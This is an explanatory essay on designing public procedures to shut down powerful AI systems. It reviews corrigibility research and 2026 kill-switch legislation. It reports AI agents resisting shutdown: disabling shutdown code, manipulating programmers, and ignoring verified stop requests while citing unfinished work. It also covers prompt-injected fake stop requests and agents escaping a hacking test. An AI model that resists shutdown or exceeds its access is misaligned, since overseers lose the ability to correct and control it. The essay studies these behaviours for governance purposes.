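# Designing collective shutdown or dismissal procedures for powerful AI systems

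## What a shutdown order from a population involves

A collective shutdown procedure is a set of rules, fixed in advance, that lets a population order an AI system to stop operating. The resulting binding instruction is a shutdown order. Dismissal means removing a system from a role, whether or not anyone also switches it off. For example, a government could dismiss an AI system from its courts but keep using it to translate documents. Legislators have begun to draft shutdown powers, but no country has a procedure that lets its population use one.

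Suppose a single AI system schedules a mid-sized country's hospitals, balances its electricity grid and pays its pensions. One winter it cuts the power to two districts, and its operator cannot explain why. Half a million people sign a petition to stop it. The company that built it points to its contract with the government, the energy minister says the hospitals cannot cope without it, and a regional parliament votes to switch it off in its region. The engineers in the control room receive three contradictory instructions and follow none of them, because nobody knows who has the authority to order a shutdown.

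A shutdown order from a population needs both legitimacy and credibility. It is legitimate if the people who issue it are entitled to do so and have followed fair rules. It is credible if the system, or whoever controls its machines, is likely to obey, or if somebody can enforce it. An order can have one without the other, since a technician can unplug the system without any authority to do so, and an operator can ignore a legitimate referendum. Each property also strengthens the other. Engineers and police have more reason to carry out an order that they think came from a fair vote, and voters have little reason to turn out if they expect everybody to ignore the result.

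A procedure has to settle at least ten things. If the rules leave one of them blank, somebody will settle it on the day.

- Trigger: what must happen before a vote, such as a petition, an incident of a stated severity or a fixed date.
- Electorate: everyone entitled to vote on the order. Each of them is an elector, and the roll is the list of their names.
- Question: what the ballot asks, and against which alternative. Whoever decides that, and the timing, is the agenda-setter. The default is what happens if no vote passes: the system continues, or its permission expires.
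- Threshold: the share or number of votes that the order needs to pass. A threshold above one half of the votes cast is a supermajority.
- Quorum: a minimum level of support or turnout. A participation quorum voids the result unless a set share of electors votes, on either side. Under an approval quorum, the votes in favour must equal a set share of all electors, whatever the turnout.
- Authentication: how the operator, or the system itself, can tell a genuine order from a forgery.
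- Execution: who acts on the order, on which machines and by when.
- Successor: who or what runs the hospitals and the grid afterwards.
- Restart: the conditions under which the system may run again, and who decides that they hold.
- Amendment: how the rules themselves can change. Making them harder to change than ordinary law is entrenchment.

Most of these settings involve a tradeoff between wrongful stops, which shut down a system that people should have left running, and missed stops, which leave running a system that they should have shut down. A higher threshold makes wrongful stops less common and missed stops more common, and an easier trigger does the reverse. The two errors need not be equally bad. People can often undo a wrongful stop, with some losses, if the restart rules work, but after a missed stop they may not get another chance to give the order.

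### Why a system might resist the order

Most software stops when ordered to, but *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argues that an AI agent, a system that chooses its own steps towards a goal, might not. The paper considers an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected score on some measure of outcomes, called its utility function. For almost any such function, the agent scores higher by continuing to operate, because it can then keep raising its score. This gives it a reason to avoid shutdown even if it has no survival instinct. A capable enough agent might disable its shutdown code, block the shutdown button, talk its programmers out of pressing it, or build another agent that has no button.

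Soares and colleagues called an agent corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown and does not try to prevent either. They listed four criteria. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents. For the narrower case of a shutdown button, Soares and colleagues set five requirements for the utility function. It must give the agent a reason to shut down when somebody presses the button, no reason to prevent the press, no reason to cause it, and a reason to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it must lead the agent to pursue its ordinary task.

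The demands about preventing and causing a press pull against each other, as a small model shows. The agent earns its ordinary score if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward $c$ for shutting down if somebody does. It can work normally, or it can spend effort on keeping the button unpressed. Let $p$ be the chance that the button stays unpressed if the agent works normally, $\delta$ the extra chance that the effort buys, $\chi$ the cost of the effort, and $v$ the score that remains after paying it. Interference then pays whenever

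$$\delta\,(v - c) > p\,\chi$$

Suppose an agent scores 100 for normal work and $c$ if its shutdown button is pressed. The chance of no press is one half, and the agent can raise it to 90 per cent with 2 points of effort. It gains from doing so if $c$ is below 95.5. If the same effort could instead raise the chance of a press to 90 per cent, the agent would gain if $c$ were above 100.5, and Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might do deliberate harm to get its button pressed. They suggest setting $c$ equal to the best score available without a press, here 100, which leaves the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed. However, Carey and Everitt (2023) point out in *Human Control* that an indifferent agent may have no incentive to maintain a mechanism that it would use only in shutdown, to make sure that it receives the correct instruction, or to avoid creating other agents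 that ignore the button.

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) reduces the task to designing an agent that shuts down when somebody presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues goals competently. Its three theorems, which cover a wider class of agents than the 2015 model, show why this is hard. Under some innocuous-looking conditions, an agent that prefers the button pressed or unpressed will try to cause or prevent the press accordingly. Agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence a later press, which is a problem for public services because a system that plans a power grid over decades has to be patient.

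Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the difficulty is so great. Thorstad's version of the problem has no button. The agent must shut down in specified circumstances when somebody requests it, must not try to prevent such requests in those circumstances, and must otherwise be competent. It may encourage a request, and perhaps should if its actions are heading for catastrophe. This version suits a population better than a button does, because a certified election result is a kind of request. Thorstad mainly objects that Thornley's first theorem describes what an agent prefers before anybody has asked it for anything. The agent may still comply when asked, just as a dog drops food it would rather eat when told to. An urgent request to stop is also evidence that carrying on is probably worse than it looked, and an agent that gives some weight to human preferences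 may rank compliance higher for that reason.

Thorstad also found the experimental record thin. In the most comprehensive study at the time, one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance that remained after explicit instructions, and no catastrophe was at stake. A newer paper, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, reports 63,000 tests on seven current models. Each test inserted a stop request into a recording of programming work and gave the model a tool to check the request's digital signature. Across the three sets of tasks, the models failed to comply in 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 per cent of tests. The open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, 11.7 per cent on command-line tasks, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3 per cent of tests in each set. Some models continued even after the tool confirmed that the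 request was genuine, citing unfinished work. These tests involved no catastrophe either, so Thorstad's central complaint still applies, but resistance can no longer plausibly be attributed to one unusual model.

The same experiments produced both kinds of error: ignoring genuine stop requests and obeying false ones. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, non-compliance on the command-line tasks rose to 47.5 per cent for Qwen and from zero to 23 per cent for Fable 5. They then hid false stop requests in files that the agents had to read, again with no way to verify them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, among the more obedient models on genuine requests, stopped in 26 of 32 cases, and Qwen stopped in none. An agent that cannot tell who is asking has to make one error or the other, which is why the list of parts includes authentication.

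Biyani and colleagues concede a large gap in their study. They measured only what happens once a shutdown request arrives, so an agent that had talked its operator out of ever making one would get a perfect score. The gap is wider with an electorate, because people who want to stop the system have to go through a campaign, a ballot and a count before there is an order.

### From one operator to an electorate

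Nearly all of this work assumes that a single party requests the shutdown. For Soares and colleagues, that party is "the programmers". Thornley assumes in a footnote that all humans want the same things, acknowledges that this is false, and sets the resulting questions aside. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) calls a single utility model, which ranks every outcome on one scale, "the typical assumption in AI shutdown problems". Assuming a single party seems reasonable as a first step for engineers, since if nobody can build a system that reliably obeys one person, nobody can build one that obeys ten million voters. But some of the definitions no longer work when more than one person can request a shutdown.

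Carey and Everitt's model has one human, who either requests shutdown or does not, and an agent that must meet three conditions. Obedience means that the agent shuts down whenever the human requests it. Vigilance means that the agent acts so that the human requests shutdown whenever continuing has a lower expected value than stopping. Caution means that shutting down never leaves the human, on average, below a neutral baseline. They prove that an agent meeting all three conditions has an expected value for the human of at least zero.

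In the winter example, no single person can stand in for "the human". The pensioners gain from the system and the two dark districts lose, so whether stopping has the higher expected value depends on how much weight each group gets. The vigilance condition is also one-sided, because a person who demands shutdown every time satisfies it. It guards against missed shutdowns but allows any number of wrongful ones.

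Caution is the condition that carries over best to a population, and the one a public service is most likely to fail. Carey and Everitt added this condition because an agent could obey every instruction and still escape shutdown by making itself so indispensable that no sensible person would give the order. A ballot does not prevent that, so someone has to have a successor ready before the vote.

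Thorstad's argument from evidence weakens as well. If 51 per cent of voters want a system stopped and 49 per cent do not, the result is little evidence of whether the system is dangerous. An agent that complies because requests are informative therefore has the least reason to comply when the result is close. Carey and Everitt also cite work showing that agents built to infer human values from instructions may ignore instructions from people who choose less than rationally. But under fair rules, a close result is as binding as a landslide. A system subject to a collective order would therefore have to treat the certified count as final and let the voters weigh the evidence. This requirement is stronger than Thorstad's and closer to the button that Thorstad wanted to drop.

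### Who holds the veto

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a very powerful AI work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and act where those wishes agree. In case the result turned out to be terrible, Yudkowsky considered a Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Alternatively, the programming team could vote to dissolve the AI. Yudkowsky argued that the programmers would be taking over the world if they adjusted the process until it gave an outcome they liked, but not if they only refused to go ahead.

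The idea is that a veto needs less authority than a command, because a "no" leaves humanity where it was. Yudkowsky noted that a team that rejects design after design until one pleases it has in effect chosen the outcome, so he would allow the programmers only about three tries, or 1.6 bits of influence (the base-2 logarithm of three). Restart rules raise the same problem, because a faction that can stop every version of a system until it gets one it likes is also choosing the outcome. Yudkowsky also asked whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagined Americans of 1800 looking in horror at the America of 2000. A further limit is timing. The Last Judge acts before the AI is set irrevocably in motion, when refusal takes away nothing that anyone already has, but the system in the winter example is already running the hospitals, so shutting it down would take away a service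 people rely on.

*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against relying on such a veto. The switch may malfunction, or reckless people who are sure of their design may remove it. Sensible people may also disable it after it has fired several times, because they conclude that it is broken and fear that a rival is about to launch something worse. This last case is the most instructive for a voting procedure, since it shows that stops that merely look wrongful can destroy the credibility of the next one. Much of the post concerns a judge whose mind the designers have "extrapolated" into something that may approve what the original person would hate. That objection does not apply to the 2004 version, in which the judge seems to be an ordinary living person, but another one does. In the post's example, Bill is one person among billions and has no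 connection to the judge. The judge may happen to protect Bill, but Bill has no say in it.

Critch and Krueger (2020) came closer to a design in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a catalogue of 29 research directions. Section 8.3 considers a single AI system that serves a committee or a diverse group. A shutdown might require full consensus among the stakeholders who oversee the system, or each stakeholder might have the authority to order one alone. Critch and Krueger suggest that different systems may call for different rules. They support shared control with the example of a hiring committee, where one sufficiently strong objection is usually enough to reject a candidate. Shared control might also ease a race between two rival institutes if each gave the other some control over how it used a new technology. Control could be shared through something as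 simple as a program that will not run until several people have entered their passwords, or by dividing the physical components among the holders.

Neither rule works for a large electorate. Suppose each stakeholder has a 1 per cent chance, in any month, of wrongly wanting to stop a sound system. If any one of them can stop it, ten stakeholders will wrongly do so in about one month in ten, and a thousand will do so almost every month. Now suppose that stopping the system requires consensus, and that each stakeholder recognises a real danger nine times out of ten. All ten will agree in about 35 per cent of real emergencies, and a thousand will almost never agree. These calculations treat people's mistakes as independent, but in practice they are correlated, which makes both results less extreme. Critch and Krueger note the first failure, in which stakeholders stop the system so often that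 it becomes useless. A workable rule for a population would require agreement from more than one stakeholder but fewer than all, and a later section covers how to calculate the number.

Critch and Krueger also warn that the power to threaten the shutdown of a system on which a society depends is easy to abuse. They would give it only to highly secure and trustworthy institutions, and would probably make it revocable on suspicion of abuse. This advice is harder to reconcile with popular control, because a body that could revoke the electorate's power to order a shutdown would itself have final control over it. The advice makes more sense for the officials who transmit and carry out an order, since their keys can be reassigned without taking away anyone's vote. Critch and Krueger also see the danger of abuse as a general argument against building systems whose surprise shutdown would cause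 widespread harm.

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) apply social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, to each stage of building an AI system. The first decision is whether to build the system for a given use. A yes/no vote could settle this, but they focus on conditional authorisation, in which stakeholders agree beforehand on what to measure and on the minimum scores the finished system must reach. Choosing the measures resembles electing a committee, and known methods can give minorities fair representation. For the scores, they recommend procedures based on the median, because a voter who demands an extreme limit can shift an average a lot but a median very little.

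Bachmann and colleagues also apply standard tests of voting rules. The participation test, which some turnout rules fail, requires that nobody get a worse result by taking part than by staying away. They are less sure about anonymity, the principle that a rule should treat all voters alike, because an AI system may affect some people far more than others. In a shutdown vote, this raises the question of whether votes from the two dark districts should count for more than votes from the rest of the country.

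The electorate's role in the framework ends with the decision to deploy. Bachmann and colleagues treat the monitoring and maintenance of a running system as a matter for larger-scale governance, outside their scope. In their formal model, the company that controls the AI is not a voter, but it ultimately decides what the system does with the voters' preferences. The framework therefore has a good deal to offer on legitimacy but leaves credibility to the company. Conditional authorisation could be extended beyond deployment. If the agreed minimum scores still applied after launch, a system that fell below them would lose its permission unless its defenders won a vote of the electorate to renew it.

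## The AI Kill Switch Act and other shutdown powers of 2026

The company that runs an AI system can usually switch it off, but it is much less clear who else can order a shutdown. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, found that no AI-specific US law gives anyone the power to halt a system in operation. Some other governments have gone a little further. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to request that a company restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the EU market. South Korean law provides for an emergency shutdown at a government agency's request, but voters hold none of these powers.

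### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the AI model Claude Fable 5 to the public. A small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers received the same model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5. In the public version, classifiers (programs that screen requests) diverted questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw them.

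The government cited a demonstrated bypass of the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. It did not publish the directive or state its legal basis. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models could do comparable things, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the bypass. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal.

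The directive proved credible. The company thought the order was wrong, and its lawyers had no published text to examine, but it still obeyed within hours. Compliance was easier because the order went to a company, which only had to cut off access to servers it controlled. The models had no part in the decision, so the episode is not evidence about whether an AI system would comply.

The directive did much worse on legitimacy. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it. In *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, complained that officials had presented their evidence verbally and that the public accounts conflict. It also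 worried about customers abroad, who learned that Washington could cut them off without warning. A badly explained shutdown may therefore do harm beyond the outage by pushing some of them towards Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can shut down.

The government also influenced releases without issuing orders. OpenAI protested but delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, on the basis of voluntary agreements. By October the administration had an unpublished framework that *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) described as licensing in all but name. Licensing reverses the default, since a new model stays off until officials approve its release.

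### What the Kill Switch Act would do

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. Two events prompted the bill: the June episode and a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test of their hacking abilities. Lieu's office cited both in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) and complained that the Commerce Department had needed to "awkwardly use an export law" in June.

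The bill covers AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than \$100 million at cloud prices. It applies only to companies that operate such a system or one that incorporates it, make it available to outsiders, and earned at least \$500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. A state utility that ran its own model and sold it to nobody would therefore fall outside the bill, even if the model controlled a national grid. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, would revise these definitions every year, so one official could change the law's coverage without a vote in Congress. The definitions therefore have almost no entrenchment, while the Bloomington ordinance, discussed in a later section, is heavily entrenched.

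Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to stop inference (running the model to produce outputs), cut off all users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would also have to consider a graduated framework for responding to credible evidence of risk. Under it, a company might slow the model's output, limit its users or computing power, disable one capability, suspend the model, or move the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. This last measure is the closest the bill comes to naming a successor. But the Secretary would only have to consider the framework, and could decide not to require backup systems, even for hospitals.

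The power to issue an order has a different trigger. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom has a veto, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Four kinds of event qualify, provided that they happen outside structured testing:

- Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
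- The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least \$100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Control is lost, in the sense that the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, altering safety restrictions, and gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

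These tests are uneven. An accident counts only if it kills ten people or does very expensive damage, whereas a loss of control counts even if it harms no one. Read literally, the fourth item covers a programming agent that rewrites a test to make it pass when its operator wanted the bug fixed. A Secretary determined to stop a system could probably find a covered incident in its records.

Yet neither event the sponsors cite clearly qualifies. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of structured testing, although a lawyer could argue that the test ended once the agents reached the open internet. In June, officials acted on a demonstrated bypass, and no one had alleged deaths, damage or a model pursuing goals of its own. The power to issue orders applies only to incidents that have already happened, so the Commerce Department would probably have had to use its export law again.

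A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must verify this by audit or inspection and report to Congress. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but must obey in the meantime. A request that the Secretary does not answer within five days counts as refused. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days. A hospital that relies on the system has no such right under the bill, and the public has no way to apply for an order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for a restart.

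Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to \$20 million a day, compared with \$2 million a day for other violations. For a company just above the revenue threshold, 25 days of fines at the maximum rate would equal a year's revenue from the system. Larger developers could afford to defy the order for longer, although the Attorney General could take them to court. Because the Secretary can impose a fine only after notice and a hearing, compliance in the first few hours would depend on the company's goodwill or its fear of later consequences.

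The bill is with the House Committee on Homeland Security. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a different bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required a kill switch on any advanced model sold in the United States but let the companies decide when to use it. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September for unanimous consent to advance the bill, a shortcut that any single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for analysing prescriptions. Paul offered a bipartisan study committee instead, but Kennedy refused because another study would mean more delay.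 The day before Kennedy's request, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, had reported that senators expected none of the AI bills before them to move. Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, called the defeat the latest of several failures in Congress to advance AI legislation.

### Switches in buildings, companies and chips

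Both bills rely on the developer to stop the model. That may not work if the developer has lost control of it, for instance because the model has copied itself across the internet, a possibility that Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raised.

Another option is to shut down the data centre where a system runs. A proposed amendment in Britain would have provided for such emergency shutdowns, but the government refused it. This power does not depend on the developer's cooperation. However, data centres often serve many customers, so closing the one that runs the grid system in the winter example might also take down a bank and a hospital's records. A copy of the system in another data centre would also keep running. The House bill, by contrast, can single out one account but needs the company to cooperate. Perez recommends both a duty on companies to maintain the ability to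 stop a system at every point where somebody could halt it, and public emergency authority over the underlying infrastructure.

OpenAI has built a switch for its own use. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. A month before OpenAI's announcement, Perez had found that no leading developer's safety framework provided for halting a model that was already running. No public procedure could stop a model as quickly as OpenAI's switch, but stopping the output does not undo what an agent has already started on other people's computers, and no American law gives anybody outside OpenAI the right to use the switch.

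A third approach puts the switch in the chips. Some researchers propose chips that stop unless they keep receiving a signal that permits them to run. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which Perez cites, describes AI chips containing many small security blocks, each of which checks a digitally signed licence. The chip attaches a fresh random number to each request, so nobody can reuse an old licence. If no valid licence arrives, the chip stops working, whether or not the company or the model cooperates.

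The main choice in such a scheme is how long each licence lasts. With 30-day licences, a decision to stop a system could take up to 30 days to have any effect, which is too late for most emergencies. With one-hour licences, the decision would take effect almost at once, but a licensing service fault lasting little more than an hour would also shut down the systems hospitals use. A population could tie renewal to a vote, so that the system's permission expires unless the electorate extends it. However, chips already in service would lack the security blocks, and whoever holds the signing key would have the real power. A later section covers how a machine can check a signed order.

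A switch that can stop a country's AI systems would also be a target for attackers. An opinion article in CyberScoop compared the House bill to the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt communications while guaranteeing the government access. Within a year, researchers had found a flaw that let unauthorised parties exploit the same access. The article conceded that the comparison is imperfect, because the Clipper Chip endangered the privacy of messages, whereas a hijacked shutdown switch would endanger the services that depend on the system. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) went further, arguing that a mandatory switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. This seems too strong in general, since companies can already turn off their own models and attackers can already try to exploit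 those controls. The argument is stronger against a single switch that works on every company's systems.

### How often anybody stops a harmful system

Perez divides any stop into four elements: the technical means of interruption, the authority to use it, the evidence that justifies using it, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. Perez took about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, to find out which elements are missing in practice. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded each incident under a protocol Perez had fixed in advance, recording whether anything had stopped the system and, if not, whether anything could have.

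Of the 1,213 incidents remaining in the analysis, roughly 80 per cent involved no stop. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing depended on the kind of harm. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, someone usually had a practical way to intervene, but no one had clear authority to use it. With vehicles, robots and autonomous agents, the main thing missing was the technical capacity. Stops were also more common for more autonomous systems.

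The 80 per cent figure calls for caution. The database contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, and some harms, such as a single faked video, may have been over before anyone could intervene. Judging whether a stop "could have" happened also involves events that did not occur, and two language models may make the same mistakes. The split between legal and technical gaps is more useful for designing a procedure. It suggests that a vote would help most with systems that somebody could already turn off if they had the authority. A vote to stop an autonomous agent achieves little if no one has built a way to stop it.

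Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

For restarts, the best model in the study comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of the second of two fatal crashes and before anyone had established the cause. It set no date for the aircraft's return. It lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again, including new software. The danger had to be gone before flights resumed, even if the investigation was incomplete. Anthropic's new classifier played a similar role to these corrections in June 2026, but the company had no published rule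 setting out in advance what it would have to prove.

Stopping a system can also make it dangerous. In 2013 a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, held by both hand brakes and air brakes. A fire broke out in the lead locomotive, and firefighters shut the engine down, following railway instructions. With no engine running, the air brakes gradually lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Canadian regulators responded with rules for securing stopped trains. An AI system that balances a power grid would need similar rules for its shutdown, and the people who order the shutdown would need to know that somebody had followed them.

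### Officials or voters

In the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) note that lawmakers want kill switches, but that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off, and when that would be justified. They also cite a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted to pause development.

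Speed is probably the best reason to leave the shutdown power with officials. Fable 5 went offline within hours of the directive, but a national vote takes weeks to organise. Perez doubts that even agencies and courts can act in time if a catastrophe unfolds before they can assemble a record, and an electorate would be slower. Officials can also use evidence that they cannot safely publish. In June the evidence was a working method for bypassing a model's safeguards, and printing it in a voters' guide would have spread the method further. Expertise is a third reason, since few voters could judge whether a new classifier had closed the gap in the safeguards, just as few airline passengers could have assessed the corrected software on the 737 MAX.

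The 737 MAX is also an argument against relying on officials. The FAA was the last of the world's main aviation regulators to ground the aircraft, two days after China. It may have delayed out of caution about thin evidence, or because of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to share the views of the industry it oversees. People who depend on one agency have no remedy if it is slow for the wrong reasons.

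Officials may also have conflicting interests, since governments buy AI systems and have disputes with the companies that make them. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?* reports that the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic, and that a federal judge found this was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a federal appeals court had upheld a designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, so the courts have not agreed about the government's conduct. An official who can turn off a company's main product has strong leverage in such a dispute. Leaving the switch with the companies, as Kennedy proposed, creates a different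 conflict of interest, because they lose revenue while the system is off.

Judicial review is a limited check on shutdown orders. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months, and a federal court blocked the order as too sweeping. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court later ruled that this was not contempt because the injunction covered only the first order. By then rigs were leaving the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies eventually went bankrupt. A company that persuades a court to overturn an AI shutdown order could likewise receive a second one the next day.

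The officials' mandate is also open to dispute. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful AI systems, but this does not show that voters want the unelected Secretary of Homeland Security to use it. The House bill would also exempt companies' non-public submissions from freedom of information laws, making it hard for voters to judge whether the Secretary was right to issue an order or to decide against one.

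Giving many people the power to shut down an AI system also has problems, because they may all fail to use it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Any rider was allowed to press the stop button, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The danger was far easier to see than a fault in an AI system would be. A shutdown procedure that gives many people this power therefore needs a trigger that does not depend on one of them acting first.

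Speed and secrecy matter most in the first days of an emergency. They are much weaker reasons to let the same officials decide whether a system stays off for years, or to leave voters with no recourse when those officials do not want to shut it down.

### The data-centre votes of November 2026

The nearest thing so far to a stop by popular vote came on 3 November 2026, when Americans voted on local ballot measures about data centres. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, restricting construction in various ways, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents of the data centres cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

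These votes show that ordinary voters are willing to refuse the AI industry something it wants. They are weaker evidence that people would vote to switch off a system, because the complaints were mainly about having a large industrial building nearby. Someone who uses a chatbot every day loses nothing by voting against a data centre if the company builds it elsewhere. The votes were also local. A town can decide what to allow on its own land, but the model that would have run there can run in another state, and most of the people it affects can't vote in the town.

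Blocking a building is also easier to enforce than stopping a running system. Like Yudkowsky's Last Judge, the voters in these towns mostly acted before the thing they were judging existed, so no patient or pensioner yet depended on it. Officials can carry out the decision by withholding a permit, and a data centre is hard to build unnoticed. Even if officials do nothing after the vote, there is still no data centre, whereas a running system continues until someone stops it.

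## Chile in 1988 and Bolivia in 2016: why a ruler obeys a vote to leave

No electorate has yet voted to switch off a running AI system, but voters have told powerful rulers to leave. In October 1988 Chileans voted against giving General Augusto Pinochet, the country's military dictator, another eight years as president, and he left the presidency in March 1990. In February 2016 Bolivians voted against letting President Evo Morales run for a fourth consecutive term, but he ran anyway. One might have expected the reverse, since Pinochet had taken power in a coup and Morales had won it in an election.

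### Why Pinochet had to face a vote

Pinochet governed with a junta made up of the heads of the army, navy, air force and national police, the Carabineros. In 1980 the junta produced a constitution, although it already had full control of the country. *The Constitution-Building Process in Chile* (Montes and Vial, 2005) gives several reasons. The officers wanted to lock in their economic programme, keep the left out permanently and have a source of legitimacy other than force. Foreign governments were also pressing them over murders and disappearances. Chile was a legalistic country, where courts and businesses worked badly without settled law. Pinochet had proposed a presidential term of 16 years. The final text gave him eight, followed by a plebiscite on another eight.

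The junta put this constitution to a vote in September 1980 and announced that 67 per cent had approved it. There was no electoral roll, and the regime had banned all political parties and appointed everyone who counted the votes. Chileans could therefore learn very little from the result about what their neighbours thought.

The 1988 vote had much better rules. The commanders nominated a single candidate, Pinochet, and voters could answer Yes or No. If Yes won, he would govern until 1997. If No won, he would stay for one more year while the country elected a president and a Congress, and would then hand over power. He would keep command of the army even if he lost, and he held it until 1998. This time there was an electoral roll, which listed 7.4 million people, and about 98 per cent of them voted. No won by 3,967,579 votes to 3,119,110, with 56 per cent of the valid votes, or 54.7 per cent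 if blank and spoiled ballots are included.

### The parallel counts and the junta

In a parallel count, someone other than the government adds up the results from individual polling tables. *Plebiscito*, a report by observers from the Latin American Studies Association (LASA), describes how this worked in Chile. The president of each table read out every vote in front of party agents and anyone else who wanted to watch. Each agent then received a signed certificate of the result, and the opposition's agents sent theirs to the No campaign's computers in Santiago. The Committee for Free Elections separately ran a quick count, which estimates the national result from a sample of tables. The National Democratic Institute, an American organisation that has a history of the project on its website, helped the committee organise the quick count.

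A small sample can be enough to show which side won. If the No share varied from table to table with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the standard error from a random sample of 735 tables would be $12/\sqrt{735}$, or about 0.4 points. That is far smaller than No's lead of about 12 points.

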